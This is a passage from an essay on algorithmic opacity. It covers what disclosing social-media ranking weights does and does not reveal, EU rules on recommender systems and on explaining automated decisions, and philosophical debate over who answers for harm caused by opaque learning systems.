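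The predictions are opaque to builders. In the example above, an engineer can explain how a 4% chance of a reply became 0.54 points, but may not know why the model predicted 4%. Publishing the code doesn't explain the predictions, because the model learned to make them from records of what users did. Narayanan adds that Twitter could not release the trained models or the data without violating its users' privacy, and that the data matter more than the code. Two different programs trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one program trained on two sets of data.

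X's redesign moved more of the system from written rules into a learned model. A researcher told Engadget that decisions were passing "out of view or understanding of even the internal engineers". One of the experts quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argued that Musk would not need his programmers to write his politics into the code, since it is enough that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. X now publishes far more than it did in 2023, but its programmers have removed rules that outsiders could have read.

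Publishing a recommender system's code does not show how the system affects people. The code Twitter released in 2023 showed that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times as many readers, because a higher score brings more reactions, which in turn change later predictions. Only Twitter could know the actual figure, and only if it had run an experiment that gave some users the boost and not others. Until someone runs such an experiment, nobody knows the effects, including the builders. If the company runs one and keeps the result to itself, the effects remain opaque only to users.

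Published code lets outsiders check some claims about a recommender system but not others. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, posted that the model's predictions of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people into responding. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that he also said X had given those predictions "a 15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. JOPR found what is probably the same change in the code. It adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other, so a reply counts for four times as much as before, not fifteen. An outsider could correct the size of the boost in minutes by reading the code, but couldn't use the code to confirm or refute the claim that the boost reduced ragebait.

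The same limit applies to critics. Amnesty International (2025) analysed Twitter's published algorithm and concluded that its design had played a central role in spreading the false stories that fuelled racist riots in Britain in 2024. Readers of the code can see that the ranking rewarded posts for provoking a response, but they cannot tell from it how much smaller the riots would have been under another ranking.

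### What users believe and what they can control

In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. Some had concluded that friends whose posts never appeared were avoiding them or had lost interest. The researchers then showed each person everything their friends had posted, next to what Facebook had selected. Many were shocked at first, particularly to have missed posts from close friends and family, but by the end most were satisfied with the selection. When the researchers contacted them again a few months later, their satisfaction was about the same as before the study, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control.

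Disclosure stopped those 40 people from blaming their friends for a decision that software had made, even though Facebook changed nothing. But users can feel in control without having it, and more recent research has tested whether the buttons that platforms provide do what users expect.

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation published an experiment with more than 22,000 YouTube users who had installed its browser extension. When a participant rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback or, for a comparison group, none. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented about 43% of the unwanted recommendations, and "not interested" about 11%.

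Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got much more encouraging results two years later. They had automated YouTube accounts each watch many videos on a single topic, then try to get rid of that topic. Clicking "not interested" removed 88% of those recommendations from the home page on average, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video. The results may differ from Mozilla's because the automated accounts had one narrow interest and clicked the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's participants had varied tastes and clicked when something annoyed them. The button apparently works for people who use it persistently, but in a survey by the same researchers, 44% of 300 American users did not know it existed.

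To benefit from such a button, users need to know that it exists and roughly how many times to press it, but they don't need to know the weights. They can't learn this from any platform's source code. Narayanan did see one practical lesson for users in Twitter's 2023 weights. Negative feedback counted for so much that users who spent a little time telling Twitter what they didn't want should see a better feed. This is a reasonable inference from the formula, but it still needs to be tested, as YouTube's buttons have been.

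Some developers would rather let users change the ranking themselves. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) present MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users inspect and change its ranking. This removes the opacity of the weights more thoroughly than publishing them does, because users set the weights. But most people never change a default setting, so the company's defaults would still determine what most of them see.

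### Experiments on what feeds do

Some of the best evidence on the effects of recommender systems comes from researchers who had no help from the platform. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One feed contained the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the posts in a random order.

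The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.) They also made readers feel slightly worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Readers did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected. A third feed, built from the posts people said they valued most, contained less anger but may also have contained more of what readers already agreed with. The study measured feelings immediately after reading, so it can't show whether they lasted.

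Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues measured a longer effect on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, describes a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds for ten days. A language model scored each post for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved high-scoring posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others. Participants who saw less of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings had taken about three years to shift by that much.

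Two points is a small change, but it came from rearranging posts for ten days. The study is also important because Piccardi's team showed, without knowing X's weights or seeing inside its model, that the order of the posts affected people's feelings.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues published the largest independent experiment on X's own ranking in *Nature* in February 2026. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative on several issues. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritize the issues Republicans cared about most. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom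 they kept following after the ranking was turned off.

Nobody could have discovered that asymmetry by reading the weights, which don't refer to politics. The asymmetry also suggests that a study that only switches a ranking off may miss effects the ranking has already had. In 2020 researchers working with Meta gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant effect on polarization. Meta's ranking may have had little influence, or its earlier influence may have persisted.

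A study of 715 American X users, published in August 2026, is relevant to the choice of weights. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared each person's stated values with the posts in their feeds, and found that X was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values. Replies seemed to be the cause. They made up only 6.8% of the interactions, but people tended to reply to posts they disagreed with, and the system seemed to learn a great deal from those replies. The study was observational and used data from 2024, so it cannot prove that replies were responsible, although Bier's statement also suggests that they were.

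Li and Gao, however, regard a reply as a sign of thought, because it takes more effort than a like. In their data, replies made up 46% of the responses to posts that linked to credible sources and 33% for less credible ones. They simulated several ways of limiting the spread of posts from unreliable sources. Changing the weights did little, and halving the weight on replies made matters slightly worse. The method that worked was to hold a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations. If Epstein is right about replies, this rule might protect people from misinformation by showing them more arguments. Only an experiment on real users could show whether it would, and X is in the best position to run one.

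### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The terms must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't use a profile of the individual to choose what to show.

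Article 27 covers the company's choices only in outline, and it doesn't cover the learned predictions or the effects. A platform can say that it considers likes and replies without giving the weights, so users can't work out why the infuriating post ranked above the holiday photo. Article 38 is more useful to someone who dislikes the ranking, because they can opt out of it without having to understand it.

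The largest platforms must also assess each year the risks their systems pose, for instance to elections and to children, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance. Under Article 40, regulators can order them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. Regulators can thus make a company explain all its choices about the system, including any it would never publish, but the company can explain the system's predictions only as far as its own engineers understand them.

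Article 40 also lets researchers ask for data that are already public, and lets those vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study risks to people in the EU. A delegated act with detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect in October 2025. Its examples of what they might request include data on recommendations and the results of tests on new features. The test results are the most valuable, because they are likely to contain what a company knows about effects. But researchers can't use Article 40 to make a platform run an experiment that it has chosen not to run. To run one themselves, they still need something like Piccardi's browser extension.

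Enforcement has so far dealt mostly with access and user choice. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. It found that X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data, misled users with its blue ticks and kept an inadequate archive of advertisements. None of these grounds concerned how X ranks posts. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. The same month, a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users choose a feed without profiling and to stop its apps from undoing that choice.

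The Commission has been slower to act on the ranking itself. In January 2025 it demanded X's internal documents on its recommender system and ordered the company to keep records of future changes. A year later it widened its investigation to include X's new model. Tech Labari's *What You Need To Know About X's New Algorithm* reported at the time that X was still under an order to preserve such data. In February 2026 the Commission went further with TikTok, provisionally finding that the app's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommendations. This kind of finding is the hardest to establish because the Commission has to show how the design affects people, whereas it could use correspondence alone to show that X had turned researchers away.

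### Gaming, trade secrets and disclosures nobody can use

Companies often say that publishing a ranking formula helps people manipulate it. Someone who reads X's weights learns that a copied link counts forty times as much as a like, and may start asking readers to copy links. But the weights apply to the model's predictions for each viewer, not to a running total, so a manipulator has to change its predictions about other people. According to Antipov, X says that groups reporting a post to bury it face a similar limit, because a report mainly affects recommendations for people who behave like the person who made it, and counts only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. JOPR reasonably warns that mass reports might still have an effect through moderation or later training.

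Narayanan replies that platforms can detect manipulation and adjust for it, though he doubted that Twitter still had enough engineers to do so. X weakened the objection further in August by publishing the weights it had withheld in January on security grounds. The objection is stronger for spam filters, because a spammer who knew the exact cutoff could stay just below it. X withheld some of those cutoffs, which seems sensible.

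Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding the weights. A rival that copied X's formula would still lack X's users and the records of their behaviour, from which the model learned nearly everything. X has released its code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The trained model is worth more to a competitor, and releasing it would also threaten users' privacy. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can object to a vetted researcher's request that would expose confidential information, but it must suggest another way to supply what the researcher needs.

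The third objection is that hardly anybody can use what companies disclose. When X published its weights, people divided the 234 for a report by the 0.5 for a like and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the probabilities that a user will report or like a post. According to X, a user is on average over a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so the chance of a report typically lowers a post's score by less than half as much as the chance of a like raises it. If people who read source code can be wrong by that much, a paragraph in the terms and conditions will not teach the public how ranking works.

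That is a good reason not to rely on users to police a platform, but it does little to justify secrecy, because other people also read what platforms disclose. Li and Gao could build their simulation because Twitter had published its formula, and outside readers explained the mistake about reports to everyone else. Users benefit more from information they can act on, such as which labels a platform has put on their account or which button removes a topic.

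### How to tell whether disclosure changes conduct

There is little evidence that publication makes a company behave differently. When Twitter released its code in 2023, readers noticed that it recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter said it used these labels only to collect statistics, and deleted them from the published code within hours. This shows that embarrassment can make a company edit its published code, but not that it changes what the company recommends. The change that Bier credits with reducing ragebait came in July 2026, before X published its current weights and before Epstein's study appeared, so neither can have prompted it.

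A regulator could test whether disclosure works by requiring platforms to publish their weights, and every later change to them, starting on different, randomly chosen dates. Throughout the test, researchers would collect feeds from a panel of users on each platform, as Milli and colleagues did, and ask them which posts they wanted to see. If disclosure works, feeds should move closer to what users say they want soon after a platform starts publishing, but not on platforms that haven't started yet. With only a couple of dozen very large platforms, the test could detect a big effect but would probably miss a small one.

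Disclosure to users is easier to test because there are so many users. A platform could show a random half of them a short explanation of why a post appeared, with a button to see fewer like it, and give the other half only the button. If the explanation is useful, the first group should use the button more effectively and rate their feeds more highly. If both groups end up with the same feeds, any improvement came from the button rather than the explanation.

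## What explanation is owed to a person affected by an automated decision

Someone denied a mortgage or a welfare benefit can't opt out of the decision the way someone who dislikes a feed can close the app. In *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* (2018), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell identify three things such a person may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to find out what to change to get the result they want next time.

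Each aim calls for different information. To understand a refusal, an applicant needs to know what rule the lender applied and why the lender thinks it a good one. To contest it, they need to see the data the lender used, so they can check it for errors, and enough of the rule to judge whether it is lawful. To change the outcome, they need to know which things within their control would affect it, and by how much. If the lender has wrongly recorded a missed payment, an applicant who discovers this can object without knowing how the score works. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough knows what to aim for, but not whether the requirement is reasonable.

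### The moral argument

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court, so he can't obey the rules or defend himself under them. He lacks what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

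Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify such a limit, she must show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that alternatives would protect it less well, and that the burden is tolerable. She thinks a right to explanation passes this test in institutions such as courts, welfare offices and many lenders, which have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

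Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness can't replace an explanation. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that handles employment discrimination. An applicant with the same score and no lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing, because a bad test result doesn't look like discrimination to most people. They would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

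Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to justify their rule by stating it and the main reasons for it. She also wants them to give a causal account of what people generally have to do to meet the rule, such as what tends to help borrowers repay. Neither explanation has to describe the software's inner workings or trace a single decision, which keeps the cost down. Many people would still struggle to use this information, so she would also give them free access to experts, much as welfare claimants used to have caseworkers they could call.

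Knowing the general rule a program follows can be enough to expose a mistake in an individual case. The Australian government used a program to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and then claimed benefits while earning nothing, the program would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight and calculate that they owed money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see, without an explanation of their own case, why their debt notices were wrong.

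### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a more personal kind of explanation, the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change in the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "You would have got the loan if your income had been 37,500." The lender can find such a change by running the model on altered data, even if nobody understands the model.

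Let x be the applicant's data, f(x) the model's score and y′ the score needed. The program searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large if the altered data score far from the target y′, and the second is large if the altered data are very different from the applicant's real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and the program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. To compare a change in income with a change in missed payments, the program divides each change by how much that quantity typically varies among applicants, then adds the results to get the distance d.

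For example, a lender might use the rule

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments

and lend to anyone who scores at least 1.0. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the lender refuses. The applicant would have passed with an income of 37,500 or with no missed payment. The table shows how far each change is from the applicant's real data if missed payments typically vary by one and incomes by either 10,000 or 5,000.

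| Change | New score | Distance if incomes vary by 10,000 | Distance if incomes vary by 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 37,500 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| No missed payment | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

Both counterfactuals are true, but they point to different actions. The applicant could act on the first by earning 25% more. They cannot undo a missed payment, so they could act on the second only by waiting until it drops off the record, or by disputing it if it is an error. A program that reports only the nearest change would mention income in one case and the missed payment in the other, although the applicant and the lender's rule are the same in both. If the program does not restrict missed payments to whole numbers, it might recommend having missed 0.4 payments, which gives a score of exactly 1.0. Wachter and her colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which reduces the risk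 that someone looks for a better job when they should be correcting a clerical error.

Neither statement shows whether the rule is fair. The rule treats one missed payment as equal to 12,500 of income, and the applicant cannot tell whether this reflects the risk of default. The lender might also have set a pass mark of only 0.6 for people in a richer district. Both counterfactuals would still be true, but the applicant would have got the loan with the same finances and an address there. A third counterfactual could reveal this, but only if the lender let the program vary the address.

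A counterfactual also describes the model in use on the day of the decision. If the applicant spends two years raising their income to 37,500, the lender may have a new model by then. Vredenburgh's causal accounts should last longer, because the factors that help people repay loans change slowly, and acting on them makes someone a better borrower as well as raising their score.

### Objections to a right to explanation

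Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral case for explanations often requires something automated systems can't provide. She imagines a bank refusing her a mortgage because she lacks a long history of loans. She might reasonably ask why that history matters. A long history may show that someone borrows responsibly, or it may simply correlate with affluence, which would be a less fair basis for lending. To judge the bank's rule, she needs to know the reason for it, and a counterfactual explanation (that she would have got the mortgage with a longer history) doesn't include that reason.

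Taylor sees three problems for the right to an explanation. It may be impossible to find the factors that made the difference in a complex system. Software has no reasons to give. And taking the right seriously would mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone scrutinised bank managers. She would instead evaluate automated decisions by their outcomes, so a system that consistently favours the rich would be objectionable however it works inside.

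Taylor's first problem is less serious for loans than for video interviews, because a lender can easily change one number in an application and run the model again. The second hardly affects Vredenburgh, who wants reasons from the people in charge. Taylor replies that companies usually keep their reasons hidden too, but that is a strong argument for a right to explanation, since the right would oblige them to stop. Her objection succeeds when the lender itself doesn't know why its model penalises a short loan history.

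Outcome statistics can't fully replace explanations. A lender that treats every group equally well on average may still refuse one person because of a typing error. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. To test whether they are rare, reviewers could take a random sample of refusals, check each applicant's data against the original documents, and count the wrong decisions that neither outcome statistics nor the ordinary appeals process had caught. A rate of one in ten thousand would support their view, but they would find it hard to dismiss a rate of one in fifty. Rudin's estimate that even a 1% error rate would put a mistake in most COMPAS forms suggests that they may be too optimistic.

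In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring explanations that people can use to advocate for themselves makes some decisions worse. Such explanations must be true and open to checking, but some decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go. An editor who had to justify every choice of manuscript with facts that anyone could verify might end up relying on authors' past sales. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation, though fairness, legality or trust may still require a full explanation in particular cases. Their argument is weaker for benefits and ordinary loans, where the institution can usually set the criteria in advance.

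### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to explanation.

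The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information, and the court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice what the agency must do. Although the phone company made the refusal, the agency had a duty to explain because the Court had held in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily.

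According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, in effect a counterfactual. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough because it would not be concise and intelligible, so a lender couldn't comply by sending applicants a file of network weights.

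The words "actually applied" make the Court's standard stricter than Vredenburgh's in one respect. She would let an institution use a complex model and explain it with a simpler one that gives similar results. Such an explanation may not accurately describe how the complex model reached its decision, and a customer could reasonably object that the simpler rule was never applied to her.

If a company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that a country can't make a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a sensible compromise, although it relies on judges and officials having the time and skill to assess what they receive.

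Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, so a lender may owe an explanation even if an employee makes the final decision. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, assessing whether people are creditworthy. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the Austrian customer would still rely on the GDPR.

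The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the wording of Article 86 unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, while the remaining provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading people have had this right since August. A lender could object that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk (FPF, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), and that no system formally has that status until those rules apply. The plain reading seems better because Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in Annex III, but a court may have to decide.

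### Harms to groups

Kroll objects that an individual right to explanation does not address whether a system treats groups fairly. If women earn less than men on average, the lender's rule might approve 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants. The lender could give each woman it refuses a true statement about her own income and missed payments, and none would learn that women's approval rate was only 70% of men's. In American hiring, regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of discrimination, and the employer may then have to justify its methods.

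Vredenburgh's free experts could partly meet this objection. An adviser who sees many refusals, whom Vredenburgh calls a "collecting point", may notice a pattern that no single applicant could. But to work out a refusal rate, the adviser would also need to know about the applicants who succeeded. A regulator with access to all of the lender's decisions could calculate the rate in minutes.

Kroll wants institutions to disclose design records, which would help the regulator a great deal. But these records would not help an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment, so a lender should also have to explain individual decisions.

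### Different explanations for different people

*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) proposes a scheme, LoBOX, that matches the explanation to the recipient's role. Developers and auditors get technical detail, such as how strongly each input influences the output. Affected people get reasons in plain language and a way to appeal. The loan applicant might receive the rule, their own data and both counterfactuals, while the regulator would also see approval and default rates for each group.

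The scheme has three stages. First, the institution removes *accidental* opacity, which comes from secrecy, poor documentation or confusing design. If the model is still too complex to understand, the institution studies it with interpretability tools and limits it to valid uses. Finally, outside audits, appeals and staff who can overrule the model are meant to give people grounds to trust the institution when they can't understand the system.

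Herrera and Calderón describe a welfare agency that sends out automatic refusals without explanation. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency then begins to give specific reasons, cite the relevant rules and offer an accessible appeal. Applicants are much better off, even though the system is as complex as before.

The final stage is the weakest. Herrera and Calderón call honest opacity "an institutional achievement", but they support the scheme with scenarios rather than results, and trust in an institution is reasonable only if its audits and appeals catch mistakes. The stakes are also high for the people who must trust the institution, since a welfare claimant can't take their claim to a rival agency.

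### When a counterfactual is not enough

If the builder knows the rule, the institution has a duty to tell the person affected. A lender with a two-line formula can easily state it, defend it and show applicants their own figures. Vredenburgh mentions Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs after a complex, proprietary model rated their teaching. Nobody would explain the ratings to them, and Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Secrecy is a poor justification, and under the EU Court's approach a judge could at least have examined the formula.

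A lender that uses a neural network may be unable to state the rule behind its decisions. It can still produce counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for a loan to be approved. One may be enough for an applicant who only wants to know how to get the loan next time, provided the lender promises to honour it for a reasonable period. An applicant with a copy of their data can also spot errors in it, but they can't challenge the rule if nobody can tell them what it is.

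Vredenburgh thinks the explanation owed depends on what is at stake, and that the right to an explanation doesn't apply to trivial decisions. When an institution imposes serious harms, such as criminal punishment, or distributes things people are entitled to, such as welfare, she would rule out opaque systems that leave people unable to learn how to comply. For scarce benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided all competitors are equally well informed.

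Credit is harder to classify. American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for every refusal, and Vredenburgh takes this to treat credit as an entitlement. She also points out that a detailed explanation of any one set of criteria matters less when banks use several scoring models. An applicant rejected by one opaque model can try another bank, but if every bank buys the same score, one unexplained score can prevent them from borrowing at all. A counterfactual, the applicant's data and regular checks on group outcomes seem enough for a small loan in a varied market, but a benefit that someone needs to live on requires more.

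An institution may be able to keep an opaque system if it changes what the system does. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) argues against letting AI largely take over decisions while people merely check its output. But it would allow opaque systems to support even high-risk decisions in other ways. For example, a network might flag benefit claims for closer review, and a caseworker would then decide each one under written rules and give the claimant the reasons.

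A caseworker's written reasons for refusing benefits explain the decision only if the caseworker really makes it. If caseworkers refuse nearly every claim that a neural network flags, the network's flags determine the outcome and the written reasons are a formality. An agency could check this by giving caseworkers old claims with some of the flags removed and others added at random. If the flags change the decisions much more than the facts of the claims do, the agency is still using an opaque system to refuse people benefits.

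## Who answers for harm when the system was opaque

A benefits agency can reverse a wrongful refusal and pay the arrears, but nobody can undo the harm when an opaque system injures or kills someone. The victim or the family will want somebody to answer for it. We usually hold people responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, but that standard is hard to apply if even the builder could not predict what the system would do.

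### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that some machines do harm for which nobody can fairly answer. With an ordinary machine, an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. For example, someone who burns the house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the candle's maker is to blame if it explodes.

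No manual can list everything that a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a business meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and nobody in the building pressed a wrong button. The argument runs:

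- People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
- The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
- Therefore none of them is responsible for what it does there.

Matthias thinks we can't avoid the conclusion by giving up such machines, because simpler ones could not do the work.

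### What makers know and control

The usual knowledge condition for blame, given in *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022), is that the person knew that harm might result *or should have known*. Philosophers disagree about when someone should have known. Michael Zimmerman thinks that blame for ignorance must trace back to an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks people can be at fault without ever having been aware of doing wrong, if the ignorance came from their own beliefs and dispositions. A developer that never thought of a danger might escape blame on Zimmerman's view but not on Sher's. On either view, a developer that knows it doesn't understand its network has been warned that the network may do something unexpected.

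The makers of a learning machine can't predict a particular failure, but they can often estimate how many failures there will be, so it is misleading to say that they can't predict what the machine will do. Suppose a company expects one serious injury in every million uses of its product, and customers use it ten million times. The expected number of injuries is ten, and the company can be almost certain that someone will be hurt, because the probability of no injuries is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

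Matthias anticipates this and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so we can't use it to decide who is responsible for one. He may be right about blame for a single accident, but the company knew the statistic when it decided to sell the product, and that decision covered all the accidents together. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", though for most victims it would be the main one.

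His most persuasive examples about control are machines that keep learning while people use them. But developers of large language models usually fix the weights before release and decide when to change them. They can also restrict what customers use the model for, monitor it for problems and withdraw the model. Although they have little control over any single output, they have a great deal of control over whether the model produces any.

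One of Matthias's cases suggests somebody can usually give an account. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and its programmers have set it to report cancer whenever the result is uncertain. Some healthy people therefore get a frightening result. Matthias says the programmers did the best they could and aren't responsible for these errors. Perhaps they aren't to blame, but they chose which kind of error to make more common, and they can explain why.

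### Choosing to deploy what nobody understands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make the most direct reply to Matthias. They argue that a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. So can a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, and the head of the road safety agency who allows it. They are less sure about the developers, who often have little say in such decisions.

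This reply covers reckless deployment, but a company might test with care, warn its customers, monitor its product and still cause a kind of harm nobody had imagined. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (the Müller who distinguished shallow from deep opacity) think society can accept this. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. They would accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible.

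Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps of this kind are tolerable, but ask who will decide which precautions were reasonable. Engineers may honestly believe that they did everything anyone could expect, and the public may disagree. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have tended to stop relying only on doctors' opinions about what was acceptable, because a profession can be too conservative or protect its own interests.

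Courts can hold a company liable even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judges found that the whole trade had fallen behind. So Kroll's idea of malpractice could still apply even though every AI developer releases networks it cannot explain. A court could find that all of them should have done more, but it would have to specify what they should have done.

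### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Even if nobody is to blame, somebody may still owe the victim something. Goetze describes a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what being a parent involves. The parents assume obligations without accepting fault, and Goetze (2021) had already separated accepting fault from assuming obligations and fulfilling them in *Moral entanglement*.

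Goetze thinks developers have a similar connection to their systems. They chose the data, set the training goal and judged when the result was good enough, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. When the system does harm, they ought to apologise, help the victims make sense of what happened, offer compensation and change the system.

The advantage of this view is that most of these duties don't depend on understanding the system. A developer that can't say why its model gave dangerous medical advice can still pay for the patient's treatment and switch the model off. But Goetze assigns the duties mainly to computing professionals, because they are best placed to anticipate harm and correct it. An individual engineer can apologise but usually can't order a recall or pay damages. The company can do both, so it should bear most of the duties.

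### One gap or four

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. The table gives an example of each, based on theirs, and the kind of remedy their approach suggests.

| What is missing | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability:** someone who deserves blame | A self-driving car causes a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Make sure that somebody knows the system's limits and has a duty to act on them |
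| **Moral accountability:** people who can explain their decisions to each other | A doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Teach the people who use the system how it works and what their own part is |
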